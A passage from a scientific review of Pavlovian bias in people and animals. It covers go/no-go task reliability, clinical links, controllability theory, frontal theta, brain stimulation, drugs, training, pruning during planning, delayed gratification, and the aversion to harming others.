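The new task evidently ranks people consistently over two weeks, but this does not show that the Pavlovian bias is a lasting trait. Both tendencies to press also include a person's general readiness to press. The Pavlovian bias is the difference between them, and may be less stable than either. The researchers also excluded about 30% of the people who completed the first session, mostly for careless answers or for failing to learn the easiest condition. An unstable score may reflect a real change in the bias rather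 than a faulty measurement, since other studies report that mood, anger, stress and fear change it.

A trait should also appear in more than one task. In *Sign-tracking bias is associated with the inhibition of motor response*, Najberg, Tapparel and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes to measure how much they looked at pictures that predicted money. In a separate go/no-go task with pictures of sugary drinks, the people who looked most at the money pictures were no faster than the others and made no more mistaken presses. No money depended on the individual drinks, so the two tasks may have engaged different responses. Still, the result gives little support for the idea that some people are generally more Pavlovian than others.

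### Anxiety, depression, trauma and smoking

Low reliability makes it hard to detect a link between the bias and mental health. Suppose the bias has a true correlation of 0.3 with a symptom, and the symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. Measurement error shrinks the expected correlation to the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the bias measure has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation would average only 0.13, and researchers would need about 435 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would average 0.22, and they would need about 155 people.

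Many clinical studies were much smaller, and their results conflict. Zorowitz and colleagues cite reports that people with generalized or social anxiety have a stronger tendency to avoid harm by doing nothing, and that people with a history of trauma have larger Pavlovian biases. They also cite a study that found a weaker bias in depression, but Burghoorn and colleagues cite another that found stronger Pavlovian control by the prospect of punishment. Both findings could be true if depression affects responses to reward and punishment differently. They could also be due to chance, since small studies with noisy measures often produce chance findings.

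Studies with larger samples have had mixed results. Burghoorn and colleagues describe a study of 785 people that found no significant association between Pavlovian bias and mental health symptoms, and one of 500 people in which those with more symptoms of low mood and anxiety had a weaker bias. A comparison of 452 people found stronger Pavlovian biases in patients with alcohol use disorder.

The study's 389 participants filled in questionnaires on alcohol, nicotine, depression, anxiety, attention problems, eating and impulsivity. No questionnaire score was related to how much more often people responded for immediate rewards. A few were related to response speed, but that measure was much less reliable. The sample came from the general population and few people had severe symptoms, which would make a real association harder to find.

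Burghoorn and colleagues also point out a problem with studies that compare accuracy separately in each condition. A tired or distracted patient may do worse in every condition, including the one that requires holding back to win. To demonstrate a stronger Pavlovian bias, researchers need to show that performance is worse specifically where the Pavlovian tendency conflicts with the correct action.

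The smoking study tested whether the bias predicts what people do outside the laboratory. Lee, Park and colleagues measured the bias before a five-week program and then recorded who quit smoking. The strength of the bias toward reward did not by itself predict who quit (p = 0.68). People who took part more regularly were more likely to quit, but this advantage was smaller in those with a stronger bias (p = 0.031). The researchers treat participation as a sign of motivation and suggest that the bias undermines people's efforts to stop.

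That explanation is plausible, since a Pavlovian urge to smoke should matter most to someone who is trying not to. But the evidence is one modest statistical interaction in 86 people, which is too weak to support the abstract's statement that a higher bias was associated with treatment failure. The bias toward reward also increased in smokers who quit. Repeating the task is unlikely to explain that increase, because practice reduced the bias in both of Zorowitz and colleagues' experiments. If abstinence caused the increase, people would find reward cues harder to resist just after they stopped smoking.

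## When can the response be suppressed?

In the 2006 simulations, each pigeon's Pavlovian weight stayed the same, but a person may correctly hold back to win money on one trial and press by mistake on the next. Psychologists have therefore looked for conditions that strengthen or weaken the Pavlovian response, and have tried to weaken it with brain stimulation, drugs, larger rewards and practice.

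### When actions make no difference

Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, proposed that the brain sets the weight by comparing two ways of predicting reward. The Pavlovian predictor has one estimate for each picture, which is how often reward follows it. The instrumental predictor has two, one for pressing and one for holding back. This lets it represent everything the Pavlovian predictor can, as well as any effect of the action, but each of its estimates rests on only some of the trials. Early on, the two estimates can therefore differ by chance even when the action has no effect. In that case, the Pavlovian predictor will tend to be more accurate until there is plenty of experience.

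In this theory, the weight is the probability that actions make no difference, given the outcomes so far. Each outcome shifts the odds, by Bayes' rule, toward the predictor that gave it the higher probability. Suppose the odds are even, so the weight is 0.5. The Pavlovian predictor gives the picture a 50% chance of reward, while the instrumental predictor gives pressing a 75% chance. A reward after a press multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.75, and the weight falls to 0.40. A press without a reward multiplies them by 0.50/0.25, and the weight rises to 0.67. If pressing brings a reward three times out of four, the weight falls in the long run. After 20 presses, 15 of them rewarded, it would be about 0.07 if the two predictions stayed the same.

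Dorfman and Gershman tested the theory online with a go/no-go task in which people could win small amounts of money but not lose any. Pressing was usually right for one picture and holding back for another, and the right choice paid on 75% of trials. These two pictures worked the same way for everyone, but a third, the decoy, differed between conditions. In the low-control condition, it paid half the time whatever people did, and in the high-control condition, pressing paid 80% of the time. The researchers measured the Pavlovian bias as the difference in accuracy between pressing to win and holding back to win.

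The bias was stronger under low control, both when 185 people each saw one kind of decoy and when 129 others saw both kinds in separate blocks. A general habit of pressing cannot explain this, because the high-control decoy rewarded pressing, which should have encouraged that habit. But the differences were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant. The researchers also excluded about 30% of participants for inaccurate responses.

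A model with a changing weight explained people's choices better than one with a fixed weight. The bias also faded during the task, as the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence because even a constant push toward pressing matters less once people have learned how much better the other action is. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* ties the weight to uncertainty about outcomes instead, and points out that Dorfman and Gershman's measure fluctuates even when people's control stays constant.

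The experiments did not include punishment. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* describes a simulated agent that faced shocks after two cues. After one cue, it escaped the shock 20% of the time whatever it did. After the other, it escaped 20% of the time if it pulled a chain and never otherwise. The agent's Pavlovian tendency became stronger with the first cue, even though pulling the chain gave the same chance of escape after either cue. The simulation shows how the idea could apply to danger, but not whether animals behave this way.

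### A brain rhythm on conflict trials

Controllability might explain why the bias changes between situations, but not why a person resists it on one trial and gives in on the next. In *Frontal Theta Overrides Pavlovian Learning Biases*, Cavanagh, Eisenberg and colleagues (2013) looked for an explanation by recording electrical brain activity from the scalps of 34 adults during the go/no-go task. They focused on theta, a rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second, over the middle of the frontal cortex, because earlier work had linked it to holding back impulsive responses.

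The researchers compared theta on conflict trials, where the Pavlovian tendency opposes the correct action, with theta on the other trials. People whose theta increased more on conflict trials had a weaker Pavlovian bias, with a correlation of −0.55. Within individuals, too, the prospect of a gain or loss had less influence on their behavior on conflict trials when their theta was high. The increase came within about a third of a second of the picture appearing, before people could respond.

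In *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases*, Swart, Frank and colleagues (2018) tested 34 people on the version of the task with left and right presses, which separates the response bias from the learning bias. Theta again increased on conflict trials that people got right, about half a second after the picture appeared and before the average response. High theta was associated with a weaker response bias but not a weaker learning bias.

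The midfrontal rhythm also became more synchronized with theta over the lateral prefrontal cortex and the motor cortex, and this synchrony predicted people's choices better than the strength of midfrontal theta alone. The improvement was small. On one measure, Swart and colleagues' model explained 39.8% of the variation in choices without brain data, 40.5% with midfrontal theta and 40.8% with synchrony between the midfrontal and motor cortex. They suggest that the midfrontal cortex detects the conflict and that communication with the other regions then prevents the impulsive response.

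It is also unclear what frontal theta represents. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* found that theta was lower when the estimated Pavlovian weight was higher, and connects this to Dorfman and Gershman's theory. Theta might therefore reflect a sense of control over outcomes as well as an effort to resist. *Striatal BOLD and midfrontal theta power express motivation for action* links theta to the drive to act.

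### Detecting a conflict too late

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often know that a compulsion, such as repeated washing, is irrational but still cannot stop. In *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether their brains fail to detect the conflict or fail to act on it. They compared 36 people with OCD and 37 healthy people on the task with left and right presses. The people with OCD had a stronger Pavlovian bias and learned more slowly.

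Both groups showed a clear increase in theta on conflict trials. The size of the increase did not differ significantly between them, but its timing did. In healthy people, the increase came mostly before the response. In people with OCD, it continued until about 800 milliseconds after the picture appeared, while their average response came at 700 milliseconds, and they showed no reliable increase just before responding. Synchrony between the midfrontal and motor cortex also increased during conflict in healthy people, but not in those with OCD.

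Pang and colleagues conclude that people with OCD detect the conflict but that the control signal comes too late or does not reach the motor cortex effectively. This would fit the experience of knowing that an action is pointless while doing it. But the pictures in the task were unrelated to the participants' compulsions, and the abnormal timing could result from the disorder instead of causing it.

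The results also complicate the earlier account of how theta helps. In the experiments by Cavanagh and by Swart, the best-fitting model had theta weakening the Pavlovian push, but in both of Pang and colleagues' groups, a model fit better if theta instead strengthened the influence of learned action values. Either change would help a person choose correctly, and the models are similar enough that modest differences between samples could change which one fits best.

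### Disturbing the brain with ultrasound

Recordings cannot show whether activity in a region causes people to resist the response. Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* by using ultrasound to interfere with activity deep in the brain. Their two targets were the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes near the presumed source of midfrontal theta, and the anterior insula, in a deep fold at the side of the brain.

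The 29 participants each attended three sessions, in an order that varied between people. They received 80 seconds of pulsed ultrasound to the cingulate in one session and to the insula on both sides in another. In the sham session, they only heard a sound that imitated the equipment. They started the go/no-go task within ten minutes and completed 320 trials.

In the sham session, people pressed more often to win gains than to avoid losses, whichever response was correct. The model that best explained their choices included a response bias, a learning bias and a "persistence" bias. The persistence bias means that a picture offering a gain acts a little like a reward in itself, so people tend to repeat their previous response to it even if that response won nothing. Compared with the sham session, the ultrasound changed the biases as follows.

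| Bias | Ultrasound to the cingulate | Ultrasound to the insula |
|---|---|---|
| Response bias | No significant change | No significant change |
| Learning bias | No significant change | Weaker |
| Persistence bias | Stronger | No significant change |

The researchers had predicted a change in the response bias. If the cingulate normally suppresses this bias at the moment of choice, disturbing the cingulate should have made the bias stronger. With 29 people, they could have missed a small effect, and the ultrasound may not have reached the part of the cingulate that generates theta. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the correlations with theta mean this region simply suppresses the bias. The insula result also shows that researchers can reduce one part of the overall bias without reducing the others.

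Weak electrical currents applied through the scalp have had conflicting effects on Pavlovian bias. Sedlinská, Bolte and colleagues (2023), in *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control*, expected stimulation over the medial prefrontal cortex to reduce the bias, but in their experiment with 60 people it strengthened the bias. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* describes an earlier experiment in which stimulation over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, farther to the side, reduced it.

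### A drug that can help or hinder

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) increases the action of dopamine and noradrenaline by slowing their removal from the gaps between neurons. In *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, Geurts, den Ouden and colleagues (2026) tested it in 100 healthy people, using the same mushroom task as Huys and colleagues. Participants took the drug on one day and a placebo on another, in both cases after learning about the mushrooms and the background patterns that predicted gains or losses. The drug could therefore affect how the patterns influenced their choices, but not what they had already learned.

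On average, the drug made no difference. But its effect depended on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind briefly, which the researchers measured with a listening test. The patterns clearly influenced choices only after the placebo in the lowest-scoring third of participants, and only after the drug in the highest-scoring third.

Geurts and colleagues suggest that this happens because the prefrontal cortex controls behavior best when the effect of dopamine and noradrenaline is neither too weak nor too strong. The drug would then help people who start below the best level and impair those already near it. The effect appeared both with patterns linked to gains and with those linked to losses, which fits a change in control better than a change only in how attractive rewards are. But working memory is only an indirect sign of a person's starting level. The same 100 people had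 shown a similar effect in a 2017 study with a different task, so the new result is not an independent replication.

Two other drugs that affect dopamine seem to reduce the bias more generally. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference* describes this effect for levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine. Scholz, Hook and colleagues (2022) studied tolcapone, which slows the breakdown of dopamine, in *Cortical dopamine reduces the impact of motivational biases governing automated behaviour*. Dopamine in the striatum also contributes to the Pavlovian urge, so a drug that raises dopamine throughout the brain could strengthen both the urge and the ability to resist it.

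### Do higher stakes help?

Resisting a Pavlovian response seems to take effort. *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases* links pupil dilation to this effort when people have to act despite the threat of a loss. If effort is the problem, people might do better when more is at stake, but a larger reward could also strengthen the urge to press, which would make holding back harder.

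Algermissen and den Ouden (2024), in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, tested these opposite predictions with 54 people. On half the trials, a red circle around the picture showed that participants could win or lose 50 points instead of 10. Participants responded more slowly on these trials, especially when the correct action conflicted with the Pavlovian tendency. But they were no more accurate, and the bias did not change.

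Accuracy did not change on conflict trials or on the other trials, where a stronger urge would have helped people choose correctly. Extra effort and a stronger urge therefore probably did not cancel each other out on conflict trials. In a model of response times, the delay came from something outside the decision itself, so people were apparently not weighing the decision more carefully. Algermissen and den Ouden suggest that people may have tried harder but used the effort ineffectively, or that the prospect of a large reward briefly interrupted what they were doing. People were playing for points in a laboratory game, so the result may not apply to decisions with serious consequences.

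Telling people the rules may help in some tasks. According to *Craving money?*, the bias seemed smaller in a go/no-go experiment in which researchers told participants what each picture required. But in the paper's own gambling task, people mistakenly bet on cues associated with money about as often when they knew the odds as when they had to learn them.

### Does practice remove the bias?

In *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space*, Ereira, Pujol and colleagues (2021) tried to train the bias away over three consecutive days. They began with 42 people who learned when to press and when to hold back, with new pictures each day. Participants gradually became less inclined to press in general, but their Pavlovian bias persisted.

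The researchers then turned the task into a game in which the player was a sheepdog. For each cartoon sheep, people chose between the words "chase" and "ignore", with no time limit, and pressed a button for either choice. They still tended to choose "chase" when they could win and "ignore" when they could lose, so in humans the bias can affect the choice of a word as well as a physical movement. But the bias had disappeared by the third day. Three further experiments each kept some features of the game and removed others.

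| Choice | Pictures | Time limit | People | Bias on day 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press or hold back | Abstract, one at a time in long runs | Yes | 42 | Yes |
| "Chase" or "ignore" | Cartoon sheep, mixed together | No | 26 | No |
| Press or hold back | Abstract, mixed together | Yes | 20 | Yes |
| Press or hold back | Cartoon sheep, mixed together | Yes | 18 | Yes |
| "Chase" or "ignore" | Abstract, mixed together | Yes | 20 | Yes |

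The successful version of the game was the only one without a time limit, and it also combined words with cartoon sheep. Ereira and colleagues suggest that labeling a sheep as something to chase may help people remember what to do. The extra time could matter just as much, because it gives slower instrumental control time to catch up with a fast Pavlovian response. No experiment tested the game with a time limit, so both explanations remain possible.

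The training made people better on conflict trials but worse on trials where the bias had been helping them. This shows that they lost the bias instead of simply learning every picture better. Their overall performance did not improve, because the bias helped half the time in this task.

Afterwards, the same people showed no significant bias in the original pressing task. The training may have carried over, but the evidence against a bias was only about 1.2 to 1. The groups were also small. The successful group had started with an unusually strong bias, although the decline remained significant when the researchers left out the first day. Practice may also reduce the bias in other conditions. In Zorowitz and colleagues' robot game, little bias remained to be measured after the first session, and in the ultrasound experiment the response bias declined from one session to the next.

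### Rats that freeze

Fear responses can be harder to suppress. A rat that expects a shock usually freezes, which may help it avoid a predator's notice but is useless if it has to run to the other side of a box to prevent the shock. Freezing also keeps the rat from learning that running works.

Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues (2010) studied rats that could postpone shocks by moving across the box. Most learned to do so, but some kept freezing and receiving shocks. Some of these rats began to avoid the shocks after damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala. Freezing had evidently helped keep them from avoiding the shocks and was not just a sign that they had failed to learn.

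Moscarello and LeDoux (2013) damaged one of two brain regions in rats, then trained them to avoid a shock signaled by a warning sound. Rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala froze less and avoided more shocks, while rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, froze more and avoided fewer. Learning to avoid a shock therefore seems to require the prefrontal cortex to suppress the freezing that the amygdala produces.

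The central nucleus can also help action as well as obstruct it. Campese and colleagues found in transfer experiments that rats need it for a threat cue to speed up an avoidance action. Removing the source of a Pavlovian response can therefore also remove something useful.

### Does the urge disappear?

Moscarello and LeDoux's experiments suggest that rats that have learned avoidance still have the tendency to freeze. Avoidance training reduced freezing at the sound even in a different box, where the rats had no way to avoid anything. This reduction depended on the infralimbic cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex that suppressed the freezing. When the researchers temporarily inactivated this region, the rats froze more, so training had not erased the link between the sound and freezing.

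Evidence from people also supports this, but less directly. Half of Cavanagh and colleagues' participants learned to hold back for a reward on roughly two-thirds or more of trials in the second half of the task. Afterwards, all participants saw the pictures in pairs and tried to choose the more rewarding one, without feedback. Both the learners and the others tended to prefer the picture that had required a press to the one that had required holding back, although the two offered similar chances of reward. The learners showed this preference even though they had earned more from holding back than the others had. Cavanagh and colleagues conclude that the learners had the same underlying bias but were better at overriding it.

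But a preference for a picture is not the same as an urge to press, and it could also come from giving actions too much credit for rewards. The learners' bias also became stronger again on conflict trials when their midfrontal theta was low, which is more persuasive evidence. If they had lost the urge altogether, a lapse in control should not have brought it back.

Suppression is therefore usually partial, and researchers who have looked for signs that the original tendency remains have generally found them. The sheepdog game is the best candidate for an exception, because the bias was absent by the third day. But nobody has checked whether the bias would return if the trained players had to answer quickly or do mental arithmetic at the same time. If it did, they would have learned to hold the urge back; otherwise, the urge itself would probably have weakened.

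## Does planning get round the response, or does the response bend the plan?

Holding back a Pavlovian response at the last moment takes effort and often fails. A planner might do better by working out beforehand what the response would lose, and Dayan and colleagues expected this to help. A pigeon that planned would foresee that pecking leads to no grain and could reject that option. In a habit system, the urge to peck and the learned preference for holding back compete as two numbers, and nothing identifies the urge as the one that loses the grain. Pavlovian misbehavior should therefore interfere more with habits than with plans.

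The prediction would explain why the Brelands' animals got worse with practice, since habits tend to take over from planning as training goes on. Dayan and colleagues proposed testing it directly by damaging the brain regions that support planning or habit and seeing how the misbehavior changes. They also mention that Köhler's chimpanzees, unlike the dogs, apparently did not run straight at food behind a fence. Chimpanzees may plan better than dogs, but the two species differ in many other ways.

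The best evidence in people comes from individual differences. *Don't Think, Just Feel the Music* (2016) compared Pavlovian-instrumental transfer with performance on a two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. If a person wins after ending up in the unusual place, stored values favor repeating the first choice, while a planner switches to the option that usually leads there. Across two samples totaling 243 people, those who planned more showed weaker transfer.

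That is what the prediction implies, but a correlation can't show that planning weakened the response. People with poor working memory, for example, might both plan less and resist cues less.

The planning and Pavlovian systems may also share knowledge. Prévost, McNamee and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning*, scanned people who were learning what cues predicted and found signs that the amygdala used a model of the task. If so, foresight could set off a Pavlovian response. Someone who worked out that a door led to danger might hesitate in front of it even if they had never been harmed there.

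### Plans that stop at a loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether a Pavlovian response can affect how people search through possible plans. Planning several moves ahead means searching a decision tree, in which each choice branches into further choices. With two options per move, eight moves give 256 possible sequences. That is too many for anyone to check, so people have to prune the tree by ignoring some branches.

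The 46 participants saw six boxes on a screen and moved between them with two keys. Each key always led from a given box to the same next box. They practiced until they could reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts, and then learned that each move won or lost a fixed amount. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, one won 140 pence, and several lost 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on the group. In each round, participants started from a random box and had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible.

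One three-move problem had two good routes. The safe route lost 20 pence, won 20 and lost 20 again, for a total of −20. The other began with a large loss, which differed between groups, then lost 20 and won 140. Its total was −20 for the group with a large loss of 140, +20 for the group with a loss of 100, and +50 for the group with a loss of 70. The last two groups therefore had to consider the moves after the large loss to find the better route.

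The model of pruning, which *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* sets out compactly, values a move as follows:

value of a move = its reward + (1−γ) × value of the best continuation

The pruning parameter γ is the probability that a person stops searching after a move and counts all later outcomes as zero. It has one value, γS, after a large loss and another, γG, after any other move. If people stop because of the loss, and not just because long plans are tiring, γS should be larger than γG.

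Suppose γG is 0.1. The two moves after the large loss are then worth −20 + 0.9 × 140 = 106. If γS is also 0.1, the planner counts 90% of this, or 95.4. If γS is 0.4, the planner counts 60%, or 63.6. The safe route is worth −18.2 in both cases.

| Large loss | True total of the route through it | Value if γS = 0.1 | Value if γS = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −44.6 | −76.4 |
| 100 | +20 | −4.6 | −36.4 |
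| 70 | +50 | +25.4 | −6.4 |

When the loss is 100, extra pruning reverses the choice. The planner values the safe route at −18.2 and the other at −36.4, so it takes the safe route and ends up 40 pence worse off. When the loss is 70, the same amount of pruning does not change the choice. People in the group with the loss of 70 did take the loss in this short problem, but they tended to avoid the same three moves at the end of a five-move plan, and so missed the gain.

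In the fitted model, the probability of ending a line of thought at a large loss (γS) was higher than the probability of ending it elsewhere (γG) for 40 of the 46 people. γS did not differ detectably between the groups, although pruning did no harm when the large loss was 140 and did the most harm when it was 70. Huys and colleagues call pruning Pavlovian mainly because it did not vary detectably with the harm it did. This stretches the usual meaning of the term, because the loss triggers the end of a line of thought rather than a movement.

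People might instead have searched to the end and given losses too much weight. For a sequence that loses 20, loses 100 and wins 140, ignoring the final win gives the same total as treating the loss of 100 as a loss of 240. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that let each person weigh every gain and loss differently. Participants did weigh the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain, but the models still could not explain their choices without extra pruning.

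A second Pavlovian effect in the same task looks more like the pigeon's behavior. One box was the gateway to the 140-pence win, and moving to it cost 20 pence. With at least two moves left, people correctly moved there more than 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer collect the win and would have earned 20 pence by moving elsewhere, but they still went to the gateway on about 40% of trials. Haas (2014), in *Weakness of Will*, distinguishes "cognitive" from "behavioral" Pavlovian failures. Pruning fits the first category because it distorts what a person considers, and attraction to the gateway fits the second because it distorts what the person does.

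### Reflex or economy?

Stopping at a large loss might also be a sensible way to save effort. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) models a planner that looks one step further along a path only if the expected benefit outweighs the time it takes, and looking further is useful only if it might change the decision.

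Suppose a path seems to be worth 20 points less than the best one found so far, and looking further would change that estimate with a standard deviation of 50 points. The path has a good chance of being the best, and the expected benefit of looking is about 11.5 points. If the path is 120 points behind, the expected benefit is only about 0.14 points. A planner that loses one point for each step of thought would continue in the first case and stop in the second. A large loss puts a path far behind, so this planner would often stop there even without a reflex.

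The two accounts differ on whether the size of the loss should affect pruning. A loss of 70 sets a path back less than a loss of 140, so a planner that prunes to save effort should search beyond it more often, while a reflex might respond to both losses in the same way. The three groups pruned equally, which supports the reflex account. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the screen marked every large loss with the same double minus sign.

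Later studies confirm that people prune but leave the cause less certain. In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) found strong pruning in 30 depressed and 31 healthy people, with no difference between the groups and no sign of the link with depressive symptoms reported in 2012. They used only the loss of 140, so the experiment did not test whether pruning persists when it leads to worse results. In their best model, the large gain mattered about three times as much as the large loss, the reverse of the 2012 result. They point out that the task does not easily separate pruning from a taste for risk, since people may accept a loss either because they planned beyond it or because they didn't mind it much.

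Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, used the loss of 70, where pruning hurts performance most. People who pruned more won fewer points, and the 40 participants with methamphetamine use disorder pruned more than the 49 healthy participants. They also answered 77% of later memory questions about the moves and their values correctly, compared with 96% for the healthy group, but the difference in pruning remained after the researchers accounted for memory. In one round, participants breathed through a mask that resisted each breath, which made them anxious. This did not increase pruning, and the methamphetamine group pruned less with the resistance, whereas a simple defensive reflex would more plausibly have become stronger.

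Brain scans suggest that pruning is a distinct process. *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning* (2017) found that the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was active when pruning influenced people's plans. This activity differed from activity linked to planning or valuation in general. According to a talk abstract in the University of Oxford's *Neuroscience Seminar Series*, every participant in the scanning work planned worse when the best sequence required a large loss.

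The 2006 prediction therefore needs a qualification. A planner can reject an action because of its bad outcome only if the search reaches that outcome, and people often stop searching early when they foresee a loss.

### Candy, numerals and clouds

Sometimes the urge remains but a change in the situation makes it harmless, as when Williams and Williams's pigeons pecked a key that had no effect on their grain. In *Responses to Quantity* (1995), by contrast, the urge left chimpanzees with less candy. Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson showed a chimpanzee two piles of candy. The pile it pointed to went to another chimpanzee and it received the other, so it had to point to the smaller pile to get more. Neither of the two chimpanzees tested learned to do so consistently, and both mostly pointed to the larger pile.

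One of the chimpanzees had learned Arabic numerals. When numerals replaced the candy, it immediately began to choose the smaller number and so received more. Boysen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1996 with five chimpanzees that had been trained to count. All five failed with candy and improved at once with numerals. The change was too fast for them to have learned a new rule, so they had apparently learned how the task worked while they were still pointing at the wrong pile.

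The failure could come from habit rather than a Pavlovian response, since these animals had got more food all their lives by reaching for the larger amount. Replacing candy with numerals both introduces a symbol and removes the sight of food. To help separate these two changes, Carlson, Davis and Leach (2005), in *Less Is More*, gave three-year-old children the same kind of choice with either treats or stand-ins for treats. Food was out of sight with all the stand-ins, but the children did better the less the stand-ins resembled a pile of treats. They did best when a mouse stood for the small amount and an elephant for the large one.

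Children also change what they see without an experimenter's help. In Walter Mischel's studies of delayed gratification, a child could have a small treat at once or wait for an adult to return and get a better one. Mischel and Ebbesen (1970), in *Attention in Delay of Gratification*, found that children waited about eleven minutes on average when both treats were out of sight, but only about one minute when both were in front of them. Some children who managed to wait sang, talked to themselves, or removed the cue, at least for a while, by covering their eyes or turning away.

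Other children kept the treat in view and changed only how they thought about it. Mischel and Baker found in 1975 that children waited longer if they imagined marshmallows as clouds than if they thought about how sweet and chewy the marshmallows were. However, the children ended the wait by ringing a bell or eating the treat, and neither is a fixed response like a peck. Distraction may simply have made waiting less boring or frustrating.

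Chimpanzees seem to distract themselves too. In *Chimpanzees Use Self-Distraction to Cope with Impulsivity*, Evans and Beran (2007) let candy build up in a container until a chimpanzee took it. The chimpanzees played with toys more when they could reach the container than when they couldn't. If they had played only to pass the time, they should have played the same amount in both cases.

### Holding one's breath

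People can choose to hold their breath, but eventually they start breathing again even if they are still trying not to. This is a reflex rather than a Pavlovian response, but it is a useful example of a built-in response that protects against a fatal mistake and that people often defeat by accident.

The urge to breathe depends more on rising carbon dioxide than on falling oxygen. Sensors in the brainstem respond to the acidity that carbon dioxide produces. Sensors in the neck also detect low oxygen, but they respond strongly only after oxygen has fallen far. This usually works well because the body produces carbon dioxide as it uses oxygen.

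Swimmers can break this link by breathing fast and deeply before a dive. This removes a lot of carbon dioxide but adds little oxygen, because blood leaving the lungs already carries almost as much as it can. The carbon dioxide sensor still works normally, but carbon dioxide takes much longer to reach the level that makes the urge to breathe overwhelming, and the swimmer can run out of oxygen and pass out underwater first. Coming up from a deep dive adds to the danger, because the pressure of the oxygen left in the lungs falls with the water pressure.

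Carbon dioxide is only one trigger of the urge to breathe. In 1954, Ward Fowler asked volunteers to hold their breath as long as they could and then take a few breaths of a gas mixture low in oxygen and high in carbon dioxide. The mixture did not improve the gases in their blood, yet they could then hold their breath again. The movement of breathing apparently relieved the urge without meeting the need for oxygen.

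### Aversion to harming others

The psychologist James Blair proposed in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995) that people have a natural response that stops them from hurting someone, whatever they hope to gain by it. Ethologists had described animals that stop attacking when an opponent shows submission, as when a dog bares its throat. Blair suggested that a similar "violence inhibition mechanism" in people makes an attacker withdraw at signs of distress, such as a sad face or crying. After a child has seen distress follow a blow several times, the thought of hitting would trigger the same withdrawal. This would fit the Pavlovian pattern of a learned trigger for an unlearned response.

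Blair reasoned that psychopaths lack this mechanism and should therefore have trouble distinguishing acts that hurt someone from acts that only break a rule, such as talking in class. Ten psychopaths did distinguish them less than ten other offenders did, but unexpectedly, they judged rule-breaking as severely as harm, perhaps because they wanted to appear reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, reduced this incentive by telling 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners identified the wrong acts.

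Moral judgments test the inhibition of action only indirectly. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* tested it more directly by measuring how much unpleasant cues made people hold back. Offenders with a stronger psychopathic tendency held back less. But brain responses to the cues did not differ between violent offenders and healthy people, and a weaker response to unpleasant cues in general does not necessarily mean indifference to a victim's distress.

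In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Fiery Cushman and colleagues tested the reaction to harmful actions themselves. Participants carried out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face, knowing nobody would get hurt. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, and this response was stronger than when people watched someone else do the same things or made harmless movements that took similar effort. Concern for a victim can't easily explain this, since there was no victim and watching the same scene had less effect.

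The reaction resembles a Pavlovian response in that it persists despite what people know. But it did not stop them from carrying out the pretend attacks. It is also unclear how much of it is innate, since nobody is born knowing what a gun does. *Models of morality* describes stored values as another possible source. These make pushing a person seem bad because similar acts have turned out badly before. Like a Pavlovian response, stored values would not reflect the fact that the gun was fake.

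Distance seems to weaken the aversion. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what appeared to be increasingly strong electric shocks. Of the 40 participants in each condition, 65% continued to the highest level when the victim was in another room and they heard only pounding on the wall. This fell to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. But moving the victim closer also made the suffering more visible and the participant easier to blame. Some participants also doubted that the shocks were real, and the deception may have been more convincing in some conditions than in others.

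In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene and colleagues (2009) asked people whether it would be acceptable to kill one man on a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. They varied distance from the victim separately from the way the harm was caused.

| How the man is killed | People who approved |
|---|---|
| Pushed by hand | 31% |
| Pushed with a pole | 33% |
| Dropped through a trapdoor by a switch nearby | 59% |
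| Dropped through a trapdoor by a switch far away | 63% |

Distance and touching the man made little difference here, but approval fell when the killer had to use muscular force on him. These were opinions about imaginary cases, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave people what looked like a real choice between letting five mice be shocked and redirecting the shock to one. The participants' answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did.

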